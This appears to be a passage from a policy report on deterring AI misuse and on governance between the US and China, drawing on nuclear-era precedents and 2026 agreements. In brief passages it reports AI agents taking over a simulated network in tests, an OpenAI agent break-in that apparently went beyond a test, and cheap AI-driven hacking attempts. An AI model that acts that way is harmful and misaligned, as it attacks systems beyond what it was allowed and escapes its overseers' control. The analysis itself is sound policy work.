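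Bombing might not work either. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Companies could rebuild data centres, put them underground or divide training among many smaller ones. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that today's largest data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

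A delay might be enough, though. If the leading country is only three months ahead, a six-month setback puts it behind. But it would then have the same reason to sabotage the new leader, and each round of sabotage would carry some risk of war.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raises the more basic objection that the threat of losing a project to sabotage gives a government no reason to abandon it. Abandoning the project means losing it for certain, while carrying on means losing it only if the sabotage succeeds. To make the government stop, a rival would have to threaten something worse, such as attacks on other targets, and that is much more likely to lead to war.

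Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably answer that a government doesn't have to choose between racing and giving up AI, because it could avoid a recursion and continue with less threatening work. It would then keep its data centres, which it might lose if it attempted the recursion. But this answer works only if both sides can tell a recursion from ordinary research.

Proponents of MAIM are less convincing when they say it works even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage, because they also want early, mild attacks to serve as warnings. A company whose training run fails for no obvious reason may not realise that it has been warned, let alone by whom or about what.

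### Sabotage as preventive war

Lawyers and strategists distinguish a pre-emptive attack, against an enemy that is about to strike, from a preventive one, against a country that might become dangerous later. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as pre-emption and argue that seeking dominance through superintelligence could itself count as an act of war. But the owner of a superintelligence project may have no plan to attack anyone, and the project might not succeed. Most governments would probably see a missile strike on its data centres as preventive war.

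Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. Cold War deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas under MAIM both sides constantly threaten to strike first. He and his co-authors feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A government that expected to reach superintelligence soon might speed up to finish before an attack. Its rival, expecting this, might attack earlier.

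Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had thought of MAIM. Russia, for instance, has a weak AI industry and might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. They are right that a frightened government could attack without a doctrine, and discussing red lines in advance could prevent some mistakes. But it is less clear how keeping data centres exposed would calm a government that already expects an attack.

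The need for MAIM depends largely on whether a superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that it could, in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A disarming attack would have to work the first time without a realistic test, against an enemy that could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its systems off computer networks. Even an attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 missiles would have only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all, if the outcomes were independent.

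If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that loses the AI race will be poorer and weaker than the winner but still safe from conquest. It would then be foolish to risk nuclear war by bombing the winner's data centres. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe, so fear of a disarming strike could start a war even if no such strike were possible.

### Alternatives and official policy in 2026

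Much of the newer work proposes making attacks on AI projects pointless instead of threatening them. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. Each would also spread out and protect its data centres, watch the other's progress closely, and prepare its society for AI-assisted attacks. This is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which needs data centres to stay exposed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience, along with ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down.

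Mazarr assumes that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no country suddenly gains an overwhelming lead. He expected a series of separate incidents instead, perhaps starting within months, and the attack on Hugging Face in July fits that description. But such an incident could also happen before a sudden leap. If a leap did come, a promise not to attack might not last long.

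Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are more sympathetic to MAIM, because mutual sabotage would slow both sides down. They don't expect it to stop AI progress permanently, and they warn that it would become dangerously unstable if companies learned to resist cyberattacks and missiles became the only means of sabotage.

Neither the United States nor China has publicly adopted MAIM. Mazarr found that American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay ahead, while Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. In September 2026 President Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues think neither country is likely to attack a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that still looks harmless, but that an attack would become more likely if one country's AI were visibly and rapidly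 improving itself. They also warn that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan, the source of most advanced chips, more likely to turn into war.

### Threatening people who misuse AI

MAIM would do little to prevent misuse of models that already exist, because sabotaging a data centre does not remove a model from the computers of people who have downloaded it.

Governments can deter other governments from the worst kinds of misuse by threatening retaliation, much as they deter other attacks. A state that released an AI-designed virus would risk losing its cities, armed forces and leaders. Smaller attacks are harder to deter, partly because threats of large-scale retaliation aren't credible. The United States would be unlikely to go to war over an espionage campaign like GTG-1002's, for example. Investigators also often can't prove who was behind a computer attack.

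Terrorist groups like al-Qaeda have little to fear from retaliation, but they depend on governments that let them operate and on people with more to lose, such as financiers, smugglers and scientists. The threat of prison or of losing a bank account might deter some of these people. AI could weaken this kind of deterrence by doing the work of some specialists, such as chemists, so that a group needs fewer people who could be deterred.

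### Making attacks fail

Deterrence by denial means persuading an attacker that the attack won't work, whereas deterrence by punishment means threatening to hurt the attacker afterwards. Denial doesn't require anyone to identify the attacker, and it can work on someone who is willing to die, but not for a failed attack. It is also less likely to start a war. Abecassis notes that strategists often consider denial more stable than punishment.

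For computer crime, AI makes denial harder by making attempts cheap. An attack is worth trying if the chance of success multiplied by the takings is greater than the cost. Take a ransom of $20,000:

- A human team that costs $10,000 per attempt needs to succeed half the time to break even.
- An AI agent that costs $168 per attempt, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra in the British test, needs to succeed only once in about 119 attempts.

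These figures leave out the risk of arrest and the work of collecting the money. Still, defences that would make a human gang give up might not discourage someone with a capable AI agent. In that case, the defences would mean fewer successful attacks but would not deter many attempts.

Denial should deter biological attacks better, because each attempt takes months of work, a laboratory and a real risk of infection or arrest. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse dangerous sequences, and governments can stockpile vaccines and detect outbreaks early. A group that expected a biological attack to fail might choose guns or explosives instead, which would be terrible but could not cause a pandemic.

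### Holding suppliers responsible

After the attacks of September 2001, some American strategists proposed deterring nuclear terrorism by threatening whoever supplied the material. After North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006, President George W. Bush warned that the United States would hold it "fully accountable" if it passed nuclear weapons or material to others. The threat relies on nuclear forensics, in which scientists compare the isotopes and impurities in a sample with records from known reactors and enrichment plants.

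Threatening retaliation makes sense against a government that deliberately sells a bomb, but much less after a theft like the one at Podolsk. The threat could even do harm, because a government that fears punishment for a theft has a reason to hide it when other countries most need to know.

AI developers are in some ways easier to deter than governments. They have offices, assets and insurers, and a court can order them to pay damages without risking a war. The threat of a lawsuit could encourage a company to test its models more carefully, watch for suspicious customers and think harder before publishing model weights.

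Nuclear power offers a precedent for assigning liability for AI misuse. Under the main international conventions on nuclear accidents, the operator of a power station has to pay for the damage even if it did nothing wrong, usually up to a limit. The company that supplied the reactor is generally exempt, because governments wanted companies to be willing to sell reactors. If governments copied this arrangement for AI, a developer would be liable for a model it ran on its own servers, but liability for a downloaded model would fall on whoever ran it, who might be a terrorist.

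Damages also deter poorly when the harm exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose releasing a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion. A company worth $100 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $10 million, and it has no financial reason to spend $50 million on a safeguard that would remove the risk. Regulators could address this by fining companies for skipping tests or ignoring warnings, even if no disaster has occurred.

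Investigators would also have trouble showing which model an attacker had used. A virus or a break-in may carry no trace of the model that helped to create it, and the attacker may have used several. American courts can't easily reach the Chinese companies that publish the best open-weight models. The United States could try to hold China responsible, as it threatened to do with North Korea, but China could answer that its companies had published the models openly and that thousands of people in dozens of countries had copies.

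## Treaties, agencies and crisis channels between rivals

It would be difficult to punish China for models that thousands of people have already downloaded. An agreement with China on how developers release future models would be more useful. The nuclear powers eventually made agreements of that kind, though the first serious attempt failed.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, offered to stop making them and dispose of the ones it had, but only after a system of international control was working. Under the plan, which Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining to enrichment, and would license and inspect the rest. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, and no member of the Security Council could use its veto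 to escape it.

Moscow objected mainly to the order of these steps. The Soviet Union would have had to let foreign surveyors look for uranium on its territory at the start, while the United States kept its bombs until the end. The surveys could also have revealed where Soviet factories were. Even after the United States gave up its bombs, its scientists would have known how to build them, while Soviet scientists would have promised never to learn. In 1946 the United States could also count on a majority in the United Nations, so Moscow expected Washington to control both the authority and the punishments.

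Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which governments would ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss inspections later. The United States refused to give up its bombs for a promise it could not check. In December the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet participation.

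Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and the first Soviet reactor started up five days before the vote on the plan. He had little reason to accept second place permanently when he expected to catch up in a few years. China's leaders could reason the same way about AI, since the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones.

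### The bargain in the NPT

By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of nuclear weapons, and both had begun to worry about who would get them next. China tested a bomb in October 1964. The Soviets especially feared a West German bomb, and they objected to an American plan for a NATO fleet whose mixed crews, including West Germans, would operate nuclear missiles. After the United States dropped the plan, the two governments could write a nonproliferation treaty together, and in August 1967 they presented identical drafts.

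The United States and the Soviet Union, which led the drafting of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, gave up very little in it. They promised not to give nuclear weapons to anyone else. Countries without the weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, they won recognition of their right to civilian nuclear technology, a commitment from the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, and an initial limit of 25 years on the treaty. The members made it permanent in 1995.

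So the rivals agreed once the limits fell mostly on other countries. Those countries had their own reasons to sign. A government that did not want a bomb still gained if inspectors could check that its neighbour wasn't building one.

The division into two classes still causes resentment. The NPT recognises as nuclear powers only countries that had exploded a device before 1967. India, which tested in 1974, has never joined, and Indian officials have called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". In 2008 the nuclear exporters allowed civilian trade with India, which gave it the treaty's main benefit without requiring it to forgo nuclear weapons. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Even so, almost every country has stayed in the NPT, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

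An AI treaty that let only some countries have frontier AI would probably cause more resentment than a nuclear treaty with the same divide, because frontier AI is useful for medicine, science and most kinds of business as well as for weapons. A country that gave it up would want generous access to other countries' models in return. It would also have to trust the supplier, because a company can cut off access to a hosted model overnight and a country can't stockpile that access as it can reactor fuel.

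### The IAEA as a model

The Soviet Union rejected Baruch's authority but joined the IAEA in 1957, because the IAEA required much less of it. The agency owned no mines or factories, did not inspect the superpowers' weapons programmes, and gave Moscow a seat on its board. It also had something to offer other countries. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) points out that the agency's statute requires it to promote civilian nuclear energy as well as to check that nobody diverts it to military use.

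At first the IAEA inspected only the plants and materials that governments had placed under its safeguards. The Soviet Union was hostile even to those inspections until about 1963. The comprehensive inspections that writers on AI admire came only after the NPT took effect in 1970, thirteen years after the agency was founded.

Afina and Lewis, writing for Chatham House, a London research institute, think an AI agency should not be modelled on nuclear inspection. Inspectors can find tiny traces of plutonium, but software leaves no such traces, and open AI models make containment even harder. Afina and Lewis would have a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration oversee releases in stages, with audits and risk assessments. Internationally, they prefer a body like the UN's climate panel, which collects evidence for governments, or the International Telecommunication Union, whose members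 regularly revise their shared rules on radio.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI. Such a panel needs much less trust between rivals than an inspectorate does, but it can only advise them.

Part of the Chatham House argument is now dated. In June 2023, Afina and Lewis wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence of an existential or catastrophic risk from AI. The evidence about extinction is still mostly theoretical, but in the British tests of 2026, models took over a hardened simulated network without human help. Afina and Lewis's point about physical traces has held up better.

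### Four proposals for AI

Huemer's treaty would follow the NPT most closely. The political scientists Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager propose "NPT+", a nonproliferation agreement that adds norms for how the countries that keep the technology may use it. They argue that no other multilateral approach has a strong record with powerful military technologies.

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe modeled his "Chips for Peace" proposal on Atoms for Peace. Under it, the United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI, and use their control of the chip supply to stop outsiders from undercutting them. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders called for something like an IAEA for superintelligence. It could inspect and audit projects above a certain level of capability or computing power and restrict how developers used the results.

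If governments adopted these proposals, the main effects would probably be as follows:

| Proposal | Who gives up what | Who gains most | Private companies | Downloadable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT-style treaty | Countries without frontier models stop trying to build them | Countries that lead now | Today's leaders keep their models, and newcomers elsewhere can't compete | Publishing a frontier model would count as spreading it |
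| NPT+ | As above, but the leaders also accept limits on use | The leaders and the countries they might attack | Governments restrict military sales as well | Norms of use would not bind criminals who have copies |
| Chips for Peace | Members accept regulation, and outsiders lose access to chips | The allies that control the chip supply, and poorer partners | Each member regulates its own | Outsiders could still publish what they train |
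| IAEA for AI | Large developers everywhere accept inspections | Countries that fear a rival's secret project | They open their sites and may have to delay a release | OpenAI would leave models below the threshold alone |

China's position is the main difficulty. An NPT-style treaty could include China among the privileged countries, but the United States would then have to accept it as an equal. Chips for Peace would probably exclude China, giving it a strong reason to make its own chips and publish its models. The Baruch Plan had a similar problem with the Soviet Union.

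Private companies pose a problem for AI agreements that the NPT's negotiators did not face, because governments controlled the laboratories that built the bomb. According to Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the White House asked Congress in March 2026 not to create a new regulator for AI. In June President Trump signed an order asking some companies to submit powerful models for a government review 30 days before release. Because the review was voluntary, it gave the government no power to make companies stop developing a model, and without that power it is in no position to promise a rival that they will.

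Downloadable models make even small gaps in a treaty serious. One more country breaking the NPT would have added one nuclear power, whereas a single developer publishing a dangerous model makes it available to everyone. Suppose ten developers could each publish such a model, and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of keeping to an agreement not to. The chance that all ten keep to it is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent.

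Sharing nuclear technology has also backfired. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and Canada could not take the plutonium back. Chips for Peace could avoid some of this risk, because a member could rent out chips in its own data centres and cut off a customer's access if they broke the rules.

### The dispute over an agreement with China

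In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) expect China to cheat on a treaty. Michaela Dodge is a researcher at the defence policy institute NIPP, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They also argue that China is behind, so a treaty that slowed everyone down would help it catch up.

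They propose that the United States and its allies deny China chips, chipmaking tools, software, cloud access and skilled workers, without seeking China's agreement. They cite estimates that this advantage will halve in five to ten years, and think good enforcement could make it take the full ten.

The fear of cheating has some historical support. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then ran an enormous secret programme to make them. But that convention had no inspections, and the limits on long-range missiles, which both sides could check, worked much better.

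Dodge and Hochberg's other main example, Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, supports their argument less well. They acknowledge that the other governments knew about the violations but lacked the will to act. Neither better inspection agreements nor the absence of a treaty would have helped.

Their alternative has enforcement problems too. They describe an alleged fraud in Singapore involving servers with restricted chips, and Chinese organisations that sought access to the same chips through cloud services.

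The historian Niall Ferguson, of the Hoover Institution at Stanford, agrees that China is behind but draws the opposite conclusion. China may fear that the United States will use its lead to launch a crippling cyberattack, and it might act first by taking control of the waters around Taiwan. It might not need to invade, because it could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and dare the United States to object.

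Ferguson therefore wants a new détente, like the easing of tension between the superpowers in the 1970s. The United States and China would use their shared dominance of AI to stop models as capable as Claude Mythos from spreading to anyone else. American companies would also make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

The weaker side has usually refused to negotiate. Ferguson accepts that Moscow was not ready to limit its arsenal until it had caught up. He thinks China has more to fear than the Soviet Union did, because he sees less self-restraint in Washington now than under President Truman. He may be right, but he offers little evidence of what Chinese leaders think.

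The plan is also late, because Anthropic released a public model of the same class a week after Ferguson's paper appeared. The AI Security Institute's estimate of how far open-weight models lag in hacking implies that they should have matched the first Mythos model between August and November. A new agreement would have to set a higher threshold.

One way to judge China's intentions would be to see whether it would agree not to publish the weights of models that pass certain tests for biological or hacking ability. This would be a real sacrifice, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. The agreement would be unusually easy to monitor without inspecting data centres, because anyone can see what a developer has published. However, a government could still let a model leak and call it theft.

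### Security Council Resolution 1540

The nearest precedent for a rule against misuse is a UN resolution about terrorists and smugglers. The NPT binds governments, but A. Q. Khan's network sold nuclear technology through private middlemen. In April 2004, two months after Khan confessed on television, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. It requires every country to:

- refuse any support to non-state actors that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
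- pass and enforce laws against making, acquiring or using such weapons, and against helping or financing anyone who tries
- account for and guard the relevant materials, and control exports and borders

("Non-state actors" here means people and groups acting without a government's lawful authority.)

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind all UN members without their signatures. The resolution therefore applies even to India, Pakistan and Israel, which are outside the NPT. President George W. Bush had asked for such a resolution seven months earlier. The United States, Russia and China could agree quickly because all of them feared terrorists with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and none had to give up any weapons of its own.

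The resolution is weaker in practice. It requires "appropriate effective" laws but leaves each government to decide what those are. A committee collects reports and arranges help, but it can't punish anyone. Nearly every country has reported at least once, but many poorer ones still lack some of the required laws or the trained customs officers to enforce them. Some governments also objected to fifteen Council members writing laws for the whole world.

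Resolution 1540 already applies to someone who uses AI to help terrorists make a biological weapon, because it covers assistance of any kind. But it does not cover cyberattacks, and it was not written with AI developers in mind. A similar resolution on AI could require every government to make its developers test models for dangerous abilities before publishing the weights, secure unpublished weights, and report serious misuse.

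Such a resolution would depend on fewer countries than the original, because only a few have data centres large enough to train a frontier model, whereas stolen uranium can cross any poorly guarded border. If those few enforced the rule, it would cover most of the danger from new models. It would not help with models already published, which a criminal can retrain anywhere.

It would also leave governments free to use AI as they liked. That would make them more willing to agree to it, but it would do nothing about state hacking or mistakes like the one in Minab. China and the United States could each veto it. China would have to decide that the danger from its companies' open models outweighed the commercial and political benefits of publishing them.

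### Hotlines, naval rules and launch notices

Some of the most durable Cold War agreements were confidence-building measures, which aim to prevent misunderstandings without limiting weapons. They appeal to rivals because each side keeps its forces and loses little if the other breaks its word.

During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages. The hotline set up in 1963 used teleprinters, and operators tested it every hour. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* by mistake, Washington used the hotline to tell Moscow why American aircraft were flying towards the area.

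The 1972 naval agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union addressed harassment between their crews at sea. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* had collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. The agreement banned mock attacks and similar provocations, and naval officers from the two countries met each year to review complaints. They kept meeting even when relations were at their worst in the 1980s, partly because they dealt with practical matters and avoided publicity.

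Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have also promised each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile tests. Notice works only if it reaches the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway told Russia that it would launch a research rocket, but the message never reached Russia's radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated.

An AI hotline might let one government explain an incident like the attack on Hugging Face to another. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Beijing might have mistaken it for an American attack, and a quick explanation could have mattered a great deal. But the American government could not have explained the break-in until OpenAI told it what had happened, and OpenAI came forward almost two weeks after the test began. A channel between governments therefore needs a rule that companies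 report such incidents to their own government quickly.

Beijing would also have to believe the explanation. Radar can show whether a missile is following the path its owner announced, but a government could describe a deliberate intrusion as an escaped experiment, and the victim would have trouble disproving it. The two governments could agree in advance on what evidence to provide, such as the agents' logs.

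A crisis channel also needs someone to answer it. In 2001, after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter, American officials had trouble getting anyone in Beijing to take their calls. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) therefore argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two countries need a habit of talking before a crisis comes.

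Rivals can also share safety technology. Jeffrey Ding's work on nuclear safety suggests starting with something simple, and methods for testing models would be a reasonable choice. Some test questions would have to stay secret, because a good test of whether a model can help make a virus contains clues about how to make one.

### Pauses without a treaty

A country or company can also stop first and hope that others follow. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. The timing suited it, because it had just finished a series of tests and the United States was about to start one. By early November the United States and Britain had stopped as well. The three countries then refrained from testing for almost three years, though no treaty required them to.

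The Soviet Union ended the testing pause on 1 September 1961 and carried out more than fifty tests in about two months, including the largest explosion ever made. It must have been preparing the tests while the pause was still in force. The United States resumed testing two weeks after the Soviet Union did.

Other unilateral steps went better. In June 1963 President Kennedy promised not to be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and the treaty banning them followed within two months. In the autumn of 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev replied with similar cuts eight days later. Bush moved first partly because he feared the Soviet Union would lose control of its weapons, and he didn't want to wait years for a treaty.

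Anthropic's pause is much smaller. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

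That estimate is not surprising. In 1958 all three countries then testing nuclear weapons stopped, but Anthropic is one of several frontier developers, and the others could carry on if it stopped. Its rivals also couldn't see whether it had stopped, whereas a large atmospheric test was hard to hide.

Anthropic has separately paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This pause probably does more to prevent misuse than the delay in training, because an unreleased model can't help an outside attacker unless someone steals it. The pause does not affect other companies' customers.

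### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Before President Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, and American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. The visit produced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to both Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

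In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) considers this a confidence-building measure and thinks people should judge it as one. Lonergan explains that it is not arms control, because it does not slow either country's work on AI and has no means of verification or enforcement.

The two governments described the agreement differently. The American statement referred to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The Chinese statement said that AI must stay under human control and that the two countries could jointly prevent its "misuse and abuse". They may define those terms differently. Lonergan notes that the Chinese government worries about threats to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security, so it might count a dissident's use of a chatbot as misuse.

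The details remained vague in November. Bessent said the dialogue would cover ways to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. If the threshold for an alert is too high, the channel may go unused until a crisis is well under way, and if it is too low, officials may learn to ignore the alerts.

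Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI.

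AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent giving two versions of that promise in the same sentence: that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". The first would rule out a drone that picks its own target, but the second might allow it. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the promise would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

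The United States and China kept competing during the talks. The new American rule on rented chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw it as one of several tests of a fragile détente. Bessent argued that American laboratories had to stay ahead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

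The superpowers also competed hard in 1972, when they signed the naval agreement, so rivalry alone need not make these talks worthless. The exchange on testing is probably the most promising part for preventing misuse. If it led Chinese developers to check their models for biological and hacking abilities before publishing the weights, it would do more against criminals and terrorists than any promise about military decisions.

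### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to bring in more countries. In 2027 it will chair the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China and Russia. In September Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker for a global agreement on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

On 30 November Burnham gave more detail about the agreement he has in mind, the "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

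- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays "out of the hands of bad actors".

The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the Miami summit.

These are negotiating aims, and even an agreed text would probably not be binding, because the G20 works by consensus and cannot enforce its statements. Trump had rejected global rules eleven days earlier. Britain's record is also mixed, since both it and the United States refused to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris in February 2025.

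Only half of the last aim concerns misuse, and the announcement gives no method for keeping AI from bad actors. Britain's domestic plans are more specific. Burnham said a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, was so fast that the attackers had probably used AI. A bill the government intends to pass would require essential services, such as hospitals and power companies, to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

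The compact could apply the same deadline to AI developers whose models cause or assist a serious attack. This would require little of the United States and China, and it would give them information to share through their new incident channel.
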